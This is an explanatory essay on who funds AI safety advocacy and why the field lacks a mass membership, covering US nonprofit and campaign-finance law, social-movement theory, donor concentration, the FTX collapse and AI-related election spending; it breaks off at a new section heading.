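# Who pays for AI safety advocacy, and what it lacks without a mass membership

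## What AI safety advocacy is, and what a membership base would be

AI safety advocacy is the organized effort to win laws, treaties or company commitments that reduce catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Advocates worry about harms on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, including AI-assisted biological weapons, attacks on physical or financial infrastructure, manipulation of whole populations, and AI systems that escape human control. Some think a loss of control could end in human extinction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it alongside hundreds of professors.

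*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a handbook chapter by Campos and Schiff on the field's history and finances, lists independent audits, transparency rules and export controls among the usual demands. The most far-reaching demand is a pause in developing more capable systems until their makers can show that the next ones will be safe. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, published an open letter calling for a pause. Others in the field oppose a pause and would rather work with the AI companies on safety research.

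A related community, usually called AI ethics, concentrates on harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination and surveillance. The two communities share some goals, including independent audits, but have a history of quarreling.

Several kinds of organization advocate for AI safety. Research institutes supply the arguments. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. It changed direction in 2005, after its staff realized that such a system might wipe people out. Policy shops, such as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington, turn the arguments into proposals that officials can use. Lobbying groups take bills to legislators, which the Center for AI Safety does through a separate arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Election committees spend money to help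 candidates win or lose. Public First, which the former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart launched in 2025, works through such committees. Protest groups try to get people to demonstrate, and the best known is PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023.

Among AI safety advocacy groups, only protest groups need ordinary people to function. The others can run on a few grants and paid staff, and many do.

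### Members, supporters, donors and staff

Advocacy groups tend to quote one large number for their backing, which may count members or only supporters. A *member* has joined a group and pays dues, votes in it or regularly works for it. A *supporter* has signed a petition, joined a mailing list or followed the group online, and has no further tie to it. The people who signed the 2023 open letters, including the eminent ones, were supporters in this sense.

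A donor may or may not be a member. A union member who pays dues is both. A foundation that gives a million dollars is not a member, but it may have more say than any member. Paid staff are a separate category because, even if they believe in the cause entirely, most have to find other work when the grant ends. A group's *base* is the members it can call on repeatedly for money, votes, letters or attendance, and a mass membership is a base large enough that politicians or companies have to take it into account.

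US election law also distinguishes members from names on a list, because a nonprofit corporation may solicit contributions for its campaign fund from its members but not from the general public. Under *Who is a member*, guidance from the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, a member must meet the organization's requirements, accept its invitation to join, and maintain a tie to it. Paying dues at least once a year is enough, as is having a significant financial stake, or reaffirming membership yearly and having real rights in running the group, such as a vote on its officers or budget. The organization's bylaws must also give its members authority to administer it.

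In 1982 the Supreme Court considered who counts as a member of an organization, in a case about the National Right to Work Committee, which campaigns against compulsory union dues. During 1976 the committee had asked some 267,000 past donors to contribute to its campaign fund, and it raised about $77,000. When a rival lobby complained, the committee answered that these people were its members, since it sent membership cards to those who replied to its mailings. The Court unanimously rejected the argument. The letters had not mentioned membership, the recipients elected no officers and had no control over how the committee spent their money, and the committee's own articles of merger stated that it "shall not have members". The justices compared the recipients with stockholders and union members, and in the words of the FEC's summary they were looking for a "relatively enduring and independently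 significant financial or organizational attachment".

The appeals court had ruled for the committee, reasoning that its past donors shared its philosophy and had shown they were willing to act on it. Shared conviction does matter in politics, and the Supreme Court was interpreting a statute against corruption in elections, so its ruling does not establish that a mailing list has no political weight. Still, the facts that decided the case distinguish a list from a membership base. The committee could write to 267,000 people, but they had no meetings where they could find each other and no way to replace the leadership, so only their addresses would have remained if the office had closed.

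The legal test is too strict in one respect for judging a movement. It would exclude a volunteer who runs a local chapter for three years but pays no dues and has no vote, though any sensible count of the group's base would include her.

### Legal forms and what they disclose

None of the usual legal forms for an American advocacy group requires it to have members. The Supreme Court observed in the same case that many states let a nonprofit have an "autonomous, self-perpetuating" board. The legal form does determine how much a group may lobby, whether it may take part in elections, and who can see its donors' names.

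Most research institutes and many policy shops are 501(c)(3) organizations, named after the section of the tax code that covers charities. Donors can deduct their gifts. In return, a charity must stay out of election campaigns completely, and lobbying may be "no substantial part" of its activities, according to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report. For most charities, no number defines "substantial". A charity can elect a numerical test instead, though fewer than 2 percent of those eligible have done so. Under that test, a charity can lobby without being taxed on it if its lobbying spending stays within 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends in a year, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the third and 5 percent of everything beyond, up to $1 million in total. A charity that spends $2 million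 a year can spend $250,000 of it on lobbying.

The allowance for what tax lawyers call grassroots lobbying is a quarter of that, or $62,500 in the example, with a maximum of $250,000. The term covers any appeal to the public to influence legislation, whoever pays for it and whether or not ordinary people run the group. A charity under this test may therefore spend four times as much on talking to legislators as on urging the public to talk to them.

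A charity is either a public charity, which draws on a variety of sources, or a private foundation, which gets its money from a few. Private foundations face stricter rules, including a 20 percent tax on any money they spend on lobbying, so a rich family that wants to pay for lobbying will usually have to do it some other way.

The obvious legal form for lobbying is the 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, such a group may lobby "as its sole or primary activity". It may also campaign in elections as long as that is not its main business. Since 2020 it has had to tell the IRS only how much its large donors gave, not their names, though it must keep the names on file in case the IRS asks for them. A charity and a 501(c)(4) often work as a pair, as the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund do.

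A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections, as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs date from a 2010 federal appeals court ruling. They must disclose the contributions they receive and the money they spend to the FEC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025).

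| Legal form | Lobbying | Elections | Who learns the names of large donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Limited | Forbidden | The IRS, but not the public |
| 501(c)(3) private foundation | Penalty tax on any amount | Forbidden | The IRS and the public |
| 501(c)(4) | Unlimited, if related to its purpose | Allowed, if not its primary activity | Usually nobody outside the group |
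| Super PAC | Not its function | Unlimited, but independent of candidates | The public, at least for the immediate donor |

Super PAC filings name only the immediate donor. That donor can be a 501(c)(4), in which case the filing leaves out the people who funded it, a gap that the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* pointed out in 2016. *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, found that the four main party-aligned super PACs took $197.7 million from affiliated groups with undisclosed donors between January 2025 and June 2026. Those super PACs aren't specific to AI, but AI groups on every side operate under the same rules.

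Funders often reveal more about who pays for AI safety advocacy than the groups they fund do. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, publishes its grants, but a rich individual who gives to a 501(c)(4) can stay anonymous.

### The claim that the field lacks a base

Siméon Campos, who founded the French AI-risk nonprofit SaferAI, and Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, think AI safety has suffered from developing without members. They begin with the field's origins in online communities of transhumanists, who look forward to humans transcending their biology, and self-described rationalists. Effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that seeks the most good per dollar, later influenced the field. A handful of private donors paid for the early work. From the start, these people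 treated AI risk mainly as a set of technical problems for researchers to solve, even though they believed everyone's life was at stake.

Campaigners on climate and animal welfare described their causes as social problems from early on. Campos and Schiff argue that how a problem is described determines who can take part. Anyone can eat less meat or join a march, but very few people can contribute to the mathematics of how an artificial agent makes decisions. With little for the public to do and little effort to reach it, few people ranked AI risk as important beside other issues until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

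Campos and Schiff think the lack of broad support hurts AI safety advocacy in several ways. One is that companies face less pressure. Their example is Henry Spira, an animal-welfare campaigner who influenced companies such as Revlon by threatening their reputations with advertisements and demonstrations while talking regularly to their employees. AI safety also concerns the conduct of a few corporations, but they think it has lacked that kind of public pressure. They think it has also lacked a radical flank, a group of militants whose demands make moderate ones look reasonable to the other side, though they concede that researchers still disagree about whether radical flanks help or hurt. They add that without broad support, people are unlikely to protest, form student groups or call their representatives.

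A movement that depends on a few rich patrons is also less resilient, because it can lose much of its funding when one of them fails. For example, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised money to AI safety groups before the exchange collapsed in November 2022.

The last problem concerns allies. Many people in AI safety are friends or former colleagues of the people who build the systems they fear, and Campos and Schiff suspect that these ties make it harder to fund anything AI companies would find hostile. Meanwhile, AI safety has largely failed to ally with the field of AI ethics, which has more obvious reasons to side with it. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology, some ethics researchers asked why he had not spoken up when Timnit Gebru lost her job there after a dispute over a paper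 on the problems of large language models. Gebru had set out to launch a "Slow AI" movement in 2022, but she sharply criticized the call for a pause because it focused on extinction.

This does not mean the elite route has failed. Campos and Schiff credit the same close ties with getting the company chiefs to sign the extinction statement, and they regard that as an unusual and powerful coalition.

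The chapter synthesizes other people's work. It does not count members, break down each group's income or test whether movements with members do better, so its case for harm rests mostly on analogy. Some of the analogies don't fully support that case. By Campos and Schiff's own account, Spira achieved what he did with few resources, which suggests that a credible threat to a company's reputation may matter more than a large membership. They also say that AI safety may most resemble the open-source internet and nuclear safety communities, both of them elite-driven. The chapter defines its subject as the set of actors who work on extreme AI risk "through and with private philanthropy", and a field defined that way will look dependent on philanthropists.

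The picture is also dated, because it describes the field only up to about 2024, when the largest AI safety protest movement was, in Campos and Schiff's words, "still very small" and consisted overwhelmingly of experts. Protest groups have since grown, and PauseAI now reports an organized presence in more than 15 countries.

Whether the claim holds up depends on three questions. The first is how concentrated the funding is, which grant records and tax filings show only in part because the law leaves some funding undisclosed. The second is what harm the concentration does. That is harder to determine, because a campaign without members may lose for other reasons, such as a richer opponent or an unsympathetic governor, and because donor money can damage a movement's credibility even if no donor ever interferes. The third is whether anyone can build a base for this cause among people who have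 mostly not yet felt the harm that advocates warn of. If nobody can, the alternative to donor-funded advocacy is no advocacy, and a good part of Campos and Schiff's criticism loses its practical force.

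## Theory: what members and large donors do to a movement

Movements struggled to build a base long before AI safety, and the standard explanation comes from economics. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Mancur Olson (1965) argued that large groups usually fail to act on a common interest, even when all their members would gain and know it.

The argument depends on what economists call a collective good, which is something that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it. Higher wages across a factory are a collective good for its workers. A treaty that prevented an AI catastrophe would be one for the whole world, since it would protect people whether or not they had paid for the campaign behind it. Each person can therefore reason that their own $50 will make no noticeable difference and that they will benefit anyway if others pay. Olson argued that this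 reasoning holds in a large group even though the campaign would collapse if everybody followed it, because nobody notices one missing payment and so nobody else stops paying because of it. He pointed out that no major modern state has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions, even with its citizens' patriotism to draw on.

Olson classified groups by whether one person's contribution makes a visible difference. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains so much from the collective good that they would pay its whole cost alone. In an "intermediate" group, nobody would do that, but the members are few enough to notice who is shirking, so they may or may not reach an agreement. In a "latent" group, nobody's contribution is noticeable, so Olson expected no action without selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether an individual contributes.

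Size matters, but a group is also more likely to get what it wants if some members care much more than others. One very rich person who cares a great deal can turn a latent group into something like a privileged one. A movement with a few big donors and millions of passive sympathizers is therefore roughly what Olson's theory predicts, and in economic terms the sympathizers are free-riding on the donors.

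Olson argued that labor unions, an apparent counterexample, built memberships in the millions by making membership compulsory. The first American unions were small and local, in trades such as printing and shoemaking. Once established, they could insist that employers hire only their members, an arrangement called the closed shop. An 1805 rule of the New York shoemakers' union barred members from working for anyone who employed a non-member shoemaker. National membership rose from 447,000 in 1897 to 2,072,000 in 1904, while strikes for union recognition rose from 140 a year to 748. By the time Olson wrote, roughly 95 percent of unionized workers had contracts that made it nearly impossible to avoid membership. Some unions also offered private benefits. The American railroad brotherhoods sold accident insurance when many insurers would not cover railroad workers, and later relied on seniority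 rights that their contracts guaranteed only to members.

This history is less conclusive than the logic. Olson warned that the strike figures might be inaccurate, and he conceded that membership growth could have caused strikes over union security as well as the reverse. His opponents rightly pointed out that during World War II, the government often made union membership binding but first gave workers an "escape period" in which to leave, and only a tiny fraction of 1 percent left. Olson compared this to the 99 percent votes that totalitarian governments report, which did little to answer the point. His better reply was that union leaders who cited such figures also said, at other times, that their unions would not endure without compulsory membership. Compulsion probably helped unions survive, but that doesn't mean most members resented paying.

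AI safety groups such as PauseAI can't make membership a condition of employment, as a union with a closed shop can. They could in principle offer members services, as the American Farm Bureau Federation did. Its membership grew from 163,000 in 1933 to more than 1.5 million in the 1950s, and Olson credited much of this growth to insurance companies and other businesses that normally served only members. He called the lobbying power of such organizations a by-product. But people who join for the insurance may not care much about the cause, and the Farm Bureau seems to have grown very rapidly at times when its policies were least popular.

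Olson admitted that his theory offers little insight into philanthropic lobbies, whose supporters want something for other people. But he wrote in a footnote that if success would bring an infinite benefit, as believers in a utopia suppose, even a minuscule increase in its probability could be worth a person's contribution. Campaigners against extinction make a similar claim about the stakes, but whether it persuades someone to pay depends on whose lives that person counts. Suppose that a $50 contribution lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in a billion. That reduction is worth one cent to a selfish person who values her own life at $10 million, and $80 million to someone who values eight billion lives at the same rate. The argument is therefore much more persuasive to people who already take very large numbers of strangers into account, such as effective altruists,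 than to everyone else.

### Organizations that run on outside money

Olson's theory raises the question of who pays for a movement if its beneficiaries do not. In *The Trend of Social Movements in America*, the American sociologists McCarthy and Zald (1973) argued that the activism of the 1960s arose because affluent people had more money to give, students and professionals could rearrange their schedules for a short burst of protest, and foundations had started to pay, rather than because ordinary people gave markedly more of their time. McCarthy and Zald tallied published foundation grants for what they called social participation, which included community groups working on open housing and some of the major civil-rights organizations. These grants rose from $3.7 million in 1962 to $54.9 million in 1969, or from 1.1 to 8.1 percent of all the grants in their data.

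McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, turned these observations into a theory. They were willing to assume that any society always has enough discontent to supply a movement if someone organizes it and an established elite backs it, whereas earlier sociologists had explained movements mainly by grievances. One of McCarthy and Zald's examples was the campaign for Medicare, the American health insurance program for the elderly. A lobby created by the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, organized old people into groups only after the bill was before Congress and the American Medical Association had claimed that the elderly weren't complaining.

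The theory distinguishes between the people who would benefit from a movement's success and the people who fund it. *Conscience constituents* provide money or labor without standing to benefit directly, as northern white liberals did in the southern civil-rights movement. McCarthy and Zald called an organization "classical" if it seeks resources from its own beneficiaries, and "professional" if it appeals mainly to sympathetic outsiders and uses few of them as workers. AI safety does not quite fit this scheme, because everyone, including donors, would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe. But most AI safety organizations operate as professional ones.

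McCarthy and Zald described part of their argument as turning Olson "on his head". It may be irrational for any one person to join a cause, but the existence of rich sympathizers invites an entrepreneur to set up an organization for them to fund. They also expected this arrangement to have costs:

- Supporters whom an organization reaches only by mail or through the media have no personal ties to it. Their giving resembles spending on inessential goods and depends on the time of year and the state of the checkbook, so the organization has to spend heavily on advertising.
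- Conscience constituents are fickle, since people with money to spare usually have several causes.
- An organization without beneficiaries among its constituents pays a "price of legitimacy", because critics can ask in whose name it speaks.
- Professional organizations tend to recruit beneficiaries for strategic purposes, such as bargaining with officials, and not to do the organization's work.

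Relying only on beneficiaries also limits a movement's funds, because poor people can give little. Combining beneficiaries and outside supporters in local chapters tends to produce conflict between people of different backgrounds. McCarthy and Zald illustrated most of these claims with examples, largely from American organizations on the left, but did not test them systematically. In her course notes *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, the sociologist Pamela Oliver calls some of their hypotheses clearly wrong and others quite useful.

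### From federations to staffed advocacy

Theda Skocpol, a political scientist and sociologist at Harvard, thinks the rise of professional organizations has been bad for democracy. In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), she described an earlier period when the largest American associations, such as the Grange, the American Legion and the national parent-teacher association, were federations. Their local chapters met regularly, elected officers and sent delegates to state and national bodies. People of different classes often belonged to the same chapter, and an ordinary member could learn to run a meeting and rise to higher office. From the 1960s, Skocpol argued, educated and wealthy Americans put their energy into staff-led groups that raise money by mail or from foundations and have few chapters or none. Such groups can be expert and effective, but they give most citizens nothing to do except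 donate, and their leaders have little reason to listen to people who don't.

Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner (2011), in *Replacing Members with Managers*, tested one part of this thesis. They used the *Encyclopedia of Associations*, a directory of American organizations, to trace advocacy groups with members and professional groups, which have none, from 1965 to 1997. They did not find that professional groups were replacing membership groups. The professional groups' share of the total did not grow, and having more of them did not slow the founding of new membership groups. In the three fields they studied closely (peace, women's issues and human rights), the number of membership groups affected the founding of professional groups, which they interpreted as a sign that membership groups provide a base for professional advocacy.

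This considerably weakens the claim that staffed groups crowded out the others, but not Skocpol's larger worry. Walker and colleagues counted organizations, so a federation of a million people counted the same as a club of fifty. They also did not examine changes within membership groups, whose "members" may increasingly be people who only send money. In a 1985 survey they discuss, Americans reported more than twice as many affiliations when asked about giving money as well as membership.

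A narrower worry is that paid staff discourage volunteers, who see that someone else is already doing the work. The evidence is mixed. Kleidman (1994) examined several campaigns and found that in each one, paid staff eroded volunteering in some ways, substituted for it in others and made it easier in others.

### What organized members can do

The political scientist Hahrie Han has studied how organizations get people to do more than give money. For *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), she compared local chapters of two national associations, one focused on health and one on the environment. Some chapters had very active members, while others in similar places did not. Han distinguished mobilizing from organizing. Mobilizers try to get as many people as possible to take an action, such as signing a petition or calling a legislator, by making it as easy as they can. Organizers give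 people responsibility, put them in teams where others depend on them, and coach them to recruit and lead others. The most active chapters did both.

A mobilizer with money can buy a bigger list and reach more people right away. An organizer needs months to train a volunteer, but that volunteer may bring in ten others and keep them coming after the grant ends. Han's work suggests that we can learn little about a base from membership numbers alone, and that donors who want quick, countable results may push groups toward mobilizing. Her comparison doesn't fully establish that organizing causes high activity, because chapters with unusually willing members may be easier to organize.

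The sociologist and historian Charles Tilly asked how outsiders judge a movement's strength. In *Social Movements, 1768–2004* (2004) he wrote that movements make public displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Sober clothes and the presence of clergy show worthiness, while matching badges and singing show unity. Marchers, signatures and letters show numbers. People show commitment by turning out in bad weather, risking arrest or making visible sacrifices, including financial ones. In earlier work Tilly suggested that the four multiply together, so a movement that entirely lacks one has no strength, however much it has of the others.

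If that is right, a large donor can help with some parts of Tilly's scheme more than others. Money can pay for banners, buses and a petition with many signatures, but signing takes almost no effort and politicians know it. Commitment is hard to buy because participants make it convincing by giving up their own time or money. When 30,000 people each pay $50, they provide evidence of commitment that a single donor's $1.5 million check does not. Tilly's scheme describes what movements display and does not by itself show that legislators respond, which later researchers tested in experiments.

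### Three accounts of donor influence

These theories explain why a movement might come to depend on large donors, but they explain less about how those donors then affect it. Scholars disagree about those effects.

One account is *channeling*, which J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert set out in a 1986 study of how the civil-rights movement was funded. Protest attracts support from wealthy people and foundations, who prefer groups that have offices, accounts and lawyers and whose methods won't embarrass them. Those groups grow faster than militant ones, and leaders of other groups notice what gets funded and hire professionals too. This can happen without any donor giving an order, and the movement may keep its goals while replacing disruptive tactics with lawsuits, research and lobbying. American tax law also encourages this shift, by limiting charities' appeals to the public more tightly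 than their direct lobbying.

*Movement capture* is a stronger claim, that a funder uses a group's dependence on its money to change what the group works on. Political scientist Megan Ming Francis developed the idea in 2019 from the early history of the NAACP, the civil-rights organization. The funder may sincerely believe that its own priorities would do more good. Capture requires only that the group would have chosen differently if it could have afforded to refuse.

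The benign account is that donors' money follows protest and keeps it going. In McCarthy and Zald's version, an organization of poor people protests, sympathetic outsiders notice and send money, and influential ones may vouch for it to the authorities. The donors provide resources the movement lacks, but the grassroots still set its direction. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society contrasts a model in which outside elites supply financing, organization and leadership with one in which the grassroots supply the critical resources themselves. The benign account is more plausible where the second model fits, because a group that could carry on without its donors can also refuse their demands.

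| Account | When large gifts arrive | Tactics afterwards | Goals afterwards | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channeling | After protest begins | Less disruptive and more professional | Broadly the same | Funders support militant groups as readily as moderate ones |
| Capture | When a group has few other sources | May or may not change | Closer to the funder's priorities than leaders or members wanted | The group had changed its priorities before the funder appeared |
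| Benign | After protest begins | Protest continues or grows | The same | Protest fades in funded groups but not in similar unfunded ones |

These accounts can all be true of different donors, or of the same donor at different times, and they are hard to tell apart. A group that turns to lobbying after a grant may have done so because it concluded that protest had stopped working. A funder who picks groups that already agree with it never needs to press them, so the movement can drift toward the funder's views without any group changing its mind. Leaders can also avoid proposing what they expect a donor to reject, which leaves no evidence in the correspondence.

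Channeling and the benign account are both hard to apply to AI safety, because they assume that a protest movement already exists when donors discover it. According to Campos and Schiff, donors and researchers built the AI safety field before there was any significant protest, so grants could not have moderated a movement that did not yet exist. The remaining questions are whether donors declined to fund the kinds of group that might have created one, and whether protest groups changed their tactics or goals once money arrived.

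### Measuring dependence: a worked example

Suppose two advocacy groups each have an income of $2 million a year. Group A gets all of it from three donors, who give 60, 25 and 15 percent. Group B gets $1.5 million from 30,000 members who each pay $50, and $500,000 from one donor.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, can also measure how far a few donors dominate a group's income. It is the sum of the squares of each donor's share of income. It equals 1 if a single donor pays for everything and is close to zero if a great many people give equally. For Group A, the index is 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15² = 0.445. For Group B, the large donor adds 0.25² = 0.0625 to the index. The 30,000 members, each with a share of 0.000025, together add only about 0.00002, so the total is still about 0.0625.

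Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of donors, which is the number of equal donors that would produce the same concentration.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $2 million | $2 million |
| Actual number of donors | 3 | 30,001 |
| Concentration index | 0.445 | about 0.0625 |
| Effective number of donors | about 2.2 | about 16 |
| Income lost if the largest donor leaves | 60 percent ($1.2 million) | 25 percent ($500,000) |

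Squaring gives large shares most of the weight, which is why Group B's effective number of donors may seem low for an organization with 30,000 dues payers. If the big donor left, that number would rise to 30,000 and the group would still have $1.5 million. If Group A lost its largest donor, it would have $800,000 from two people, and its effective number of donors would fall to about 1.9.

The index treats every donor as independent, which is often wrong. If Group A's three donors all follow the same adviser, the group in effect has one donor. Members can also leave together. If Group B recruited its 30,000 members by mail and they have never met, McCarthy and Zald would expect their money to be unstable. If 30 percent of them did not renew after a bad news story, Group B would lose $450,000, nearly as much as if its large donor had left.

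The index also counts only money, so it leaves out volunteers' work and the leaders whom Han's organizers try to develop. It doesn't measure who votes on strategy either. Group B's index would be the same whether its 30,000 members elected the board or only received a newsletter while the board chose its own successors. The National Right to Work Committee could have scored well because it had a long list of past donors, though they had no vote. Group A might give votes to a few hundred volunteers who pay nothing. They could then replace its leaders, but they would have to replace the largest donor's $1.2 million if that donor objected to the new ones.

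## Financial records: who pays for AI safety advocacy

The AI safety field as a whole depends on its largest donor even more than Group A did in the worked example. That donor, Coefficient Giving, mostly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding" (mostly recruiting and training people) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

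A lifetime total is harder to find. Longterm Wiki (2026), a database compiled largely by software, cites an analysis from the LessWrong forum that counted about $336 million in AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024. Adding 2025 and the expected commitments for 2026 brings the total to about $1.7 billion, more than half of it from a single year. The true total is probably higher. Coefficient's figure for 2024 alone is half of what the analysis counted for all eight years, so the analysis probably missed some grants or used a narrower definition. Coefficient's totals also don't appear to include all its grants for AI policy.

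Most of the grants that Coefficient singles out pay for research. It recently approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for Resolution, a new organization led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Redwood Research, a technical lab, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, will get $68 million over three. Policy groups also receive large grants, though smaller than these. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got $11.5 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's grant record, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. Like the research groups, it doesn't need a membership to do its work.

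### The other large funders

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant seekers, estimates how much each main funder gives. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, comes after Coefficient and directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. It made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025 and planned to give between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, so he favors restricting AI more openly than the other funders in the bulletin.

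The bulletin's figures for 2025 add up to about $554 million, of which Coefficient gave 72 percent. The concentration index from the worked example is 0.54, and the effective number of donors is about 1.8. Using Coefficient's own total of $351 million instead of the bulletin's $400 million raises the effective number to about 2.0. These are rough estimates, because the bulletin relies partly on guesses and counts some money twice, for instance when one funder gives through another. The estimates also count Longview's clients as one donor, which is reasonable to the extent that they follow its advice.

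Funding should become a little less concentrated in 2026. If every funder gives what the bulletin expects, the total will be about $1.8 billion, Coefficient's share will fall to 56 percent, and the effective number of donors will rise to about 2.6. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 but may give around $250 million in 2026. The field is becoming less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna partly by relying more on wealth that AI companies created.

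The bulletin leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 call for a pause. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the institute a large holding of the token Shiba Inu. The institute valued the gift at about $665 million in its tax filing for that year, far more than it had raised in all its earlier years. Because a gift this large works like an endowment, the institute doesn't have to ask Coefficient or anyone else to renew its funding. It can therefore back unpopular demands such as a pause, but it also has no financial need for members.

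### What the FTX collapse cost

Some AI safety groups found out in November 2022 how risky it is to depend on one donor. That February, Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation had launched the FTX Future Fund, which had AI as one of its main interests and planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September it reported about $160 million in commitments. On November 10, after customers rushed to withdraw money from FTX, the fund's entire staff resigned and warned that the fund would be unable to honor many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

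Groups still waiting for their grants lost money they had planned to spend, and groups that had already received grants risked having to return them. American bankruptcy law lets the administrators of a failed company recover payments it made in the two years before the filing, if the company was insolvent at the time and received nothing of comparable value in return. A charitable grant easily meets the second condition, and a charity can have to repay it even if it acted in good faith. Effective Ventures, the umbrella organization for several effective altruist charities, agreed to return $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The administrators also sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million it had received between May and September of that year. The Alignment Research Center, a technical research group, chose to return a $1.25 million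 grant.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money. But it also paused most new commitments on long-term risks for a few weeks, then raised its standard for funding them because less money was available for the same causes. FTX's collapse left many groups more dependent on Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor.

Group B in the worked example was much less exposed to this kind of loss, because its 30,000 members are unlikely to go bankrupt at the same time and no bankruptcy court would pursue a group to recover a $50 subscription.

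### Public First Action

Election money follows different routes from research grants. In February 2026, Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) at the center of the Public First network, received $20 million from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic said that few organized efforts were mobilizing people who understood the stakes, while vast sums were going to groups on the other side. Journalists assumed the money would help elect candidates, and Bloomberg headlined Birnbaum's story *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*.

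That was wrong, as Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed about two months later. Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the gift to influence federal elections, but neither had said so publicly. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer, a newsletter on AI politics, asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, as Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reported, bringing its total to $40 million. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) quotes the company as saying that neither gift may influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

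This restriction still leaves Public First Action room to influence elections. Elections can't be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity, which people usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on them. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on education and policy, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections and stay under half. It can also run advertisements that praise a politician without telling anyone how to vote. One said that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards.

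Public First Action, a nonprofit, passes money to three super PACs. Public First is bipartisan, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values supports Republicans. In spring 2026, Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that the nonprofit had given the three super PACs at least $5.5 million. Anthropic was the nonprofit's only publicly known donor, and Anthropic's money could not go to them, so the $5.5 million must have come from donors whom Public First Action does not name. The group said its policy is not to comment on its donors.

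Other donors gave directly to the super PACs, so their names are public. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), the Public First super PAC had raised $4.91 million by September 30. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million. The Anthropic researchers Peter Lofgren, Shauna Kravec, Jan Leike and Nicholas Joseph gave between $250,000 and $1 million each. These five gave about $3.15 million, or 64 percent of the total. Anthropic's chief executive and staff can spend their own money on elections even though the company can't. The largest individual donor from outside the AI companies was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. He told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending.

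The Public First super PAC reported no independent expenditures. It acts at least partly as a conduit, sending $740,000 to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values in early 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

The network's election spending far exceeds what these named donors gave. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million in combined primary spending by Public First's network and its main opponent, Leading the Future. Of this, $21.3 million went on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote an AI safety bill and whom Public First supported. Leading the Future spent about $26 million on primaries, according to a CNBC count cited in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Subtracting that from Sledge's total leaves roughly $25 million for Public First's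 network. Most of that money came from people whom Public First Action does not name, unless the two partisan super PACs received far larger gifts from named donors than the bipartisan one did.

### Leading the Future

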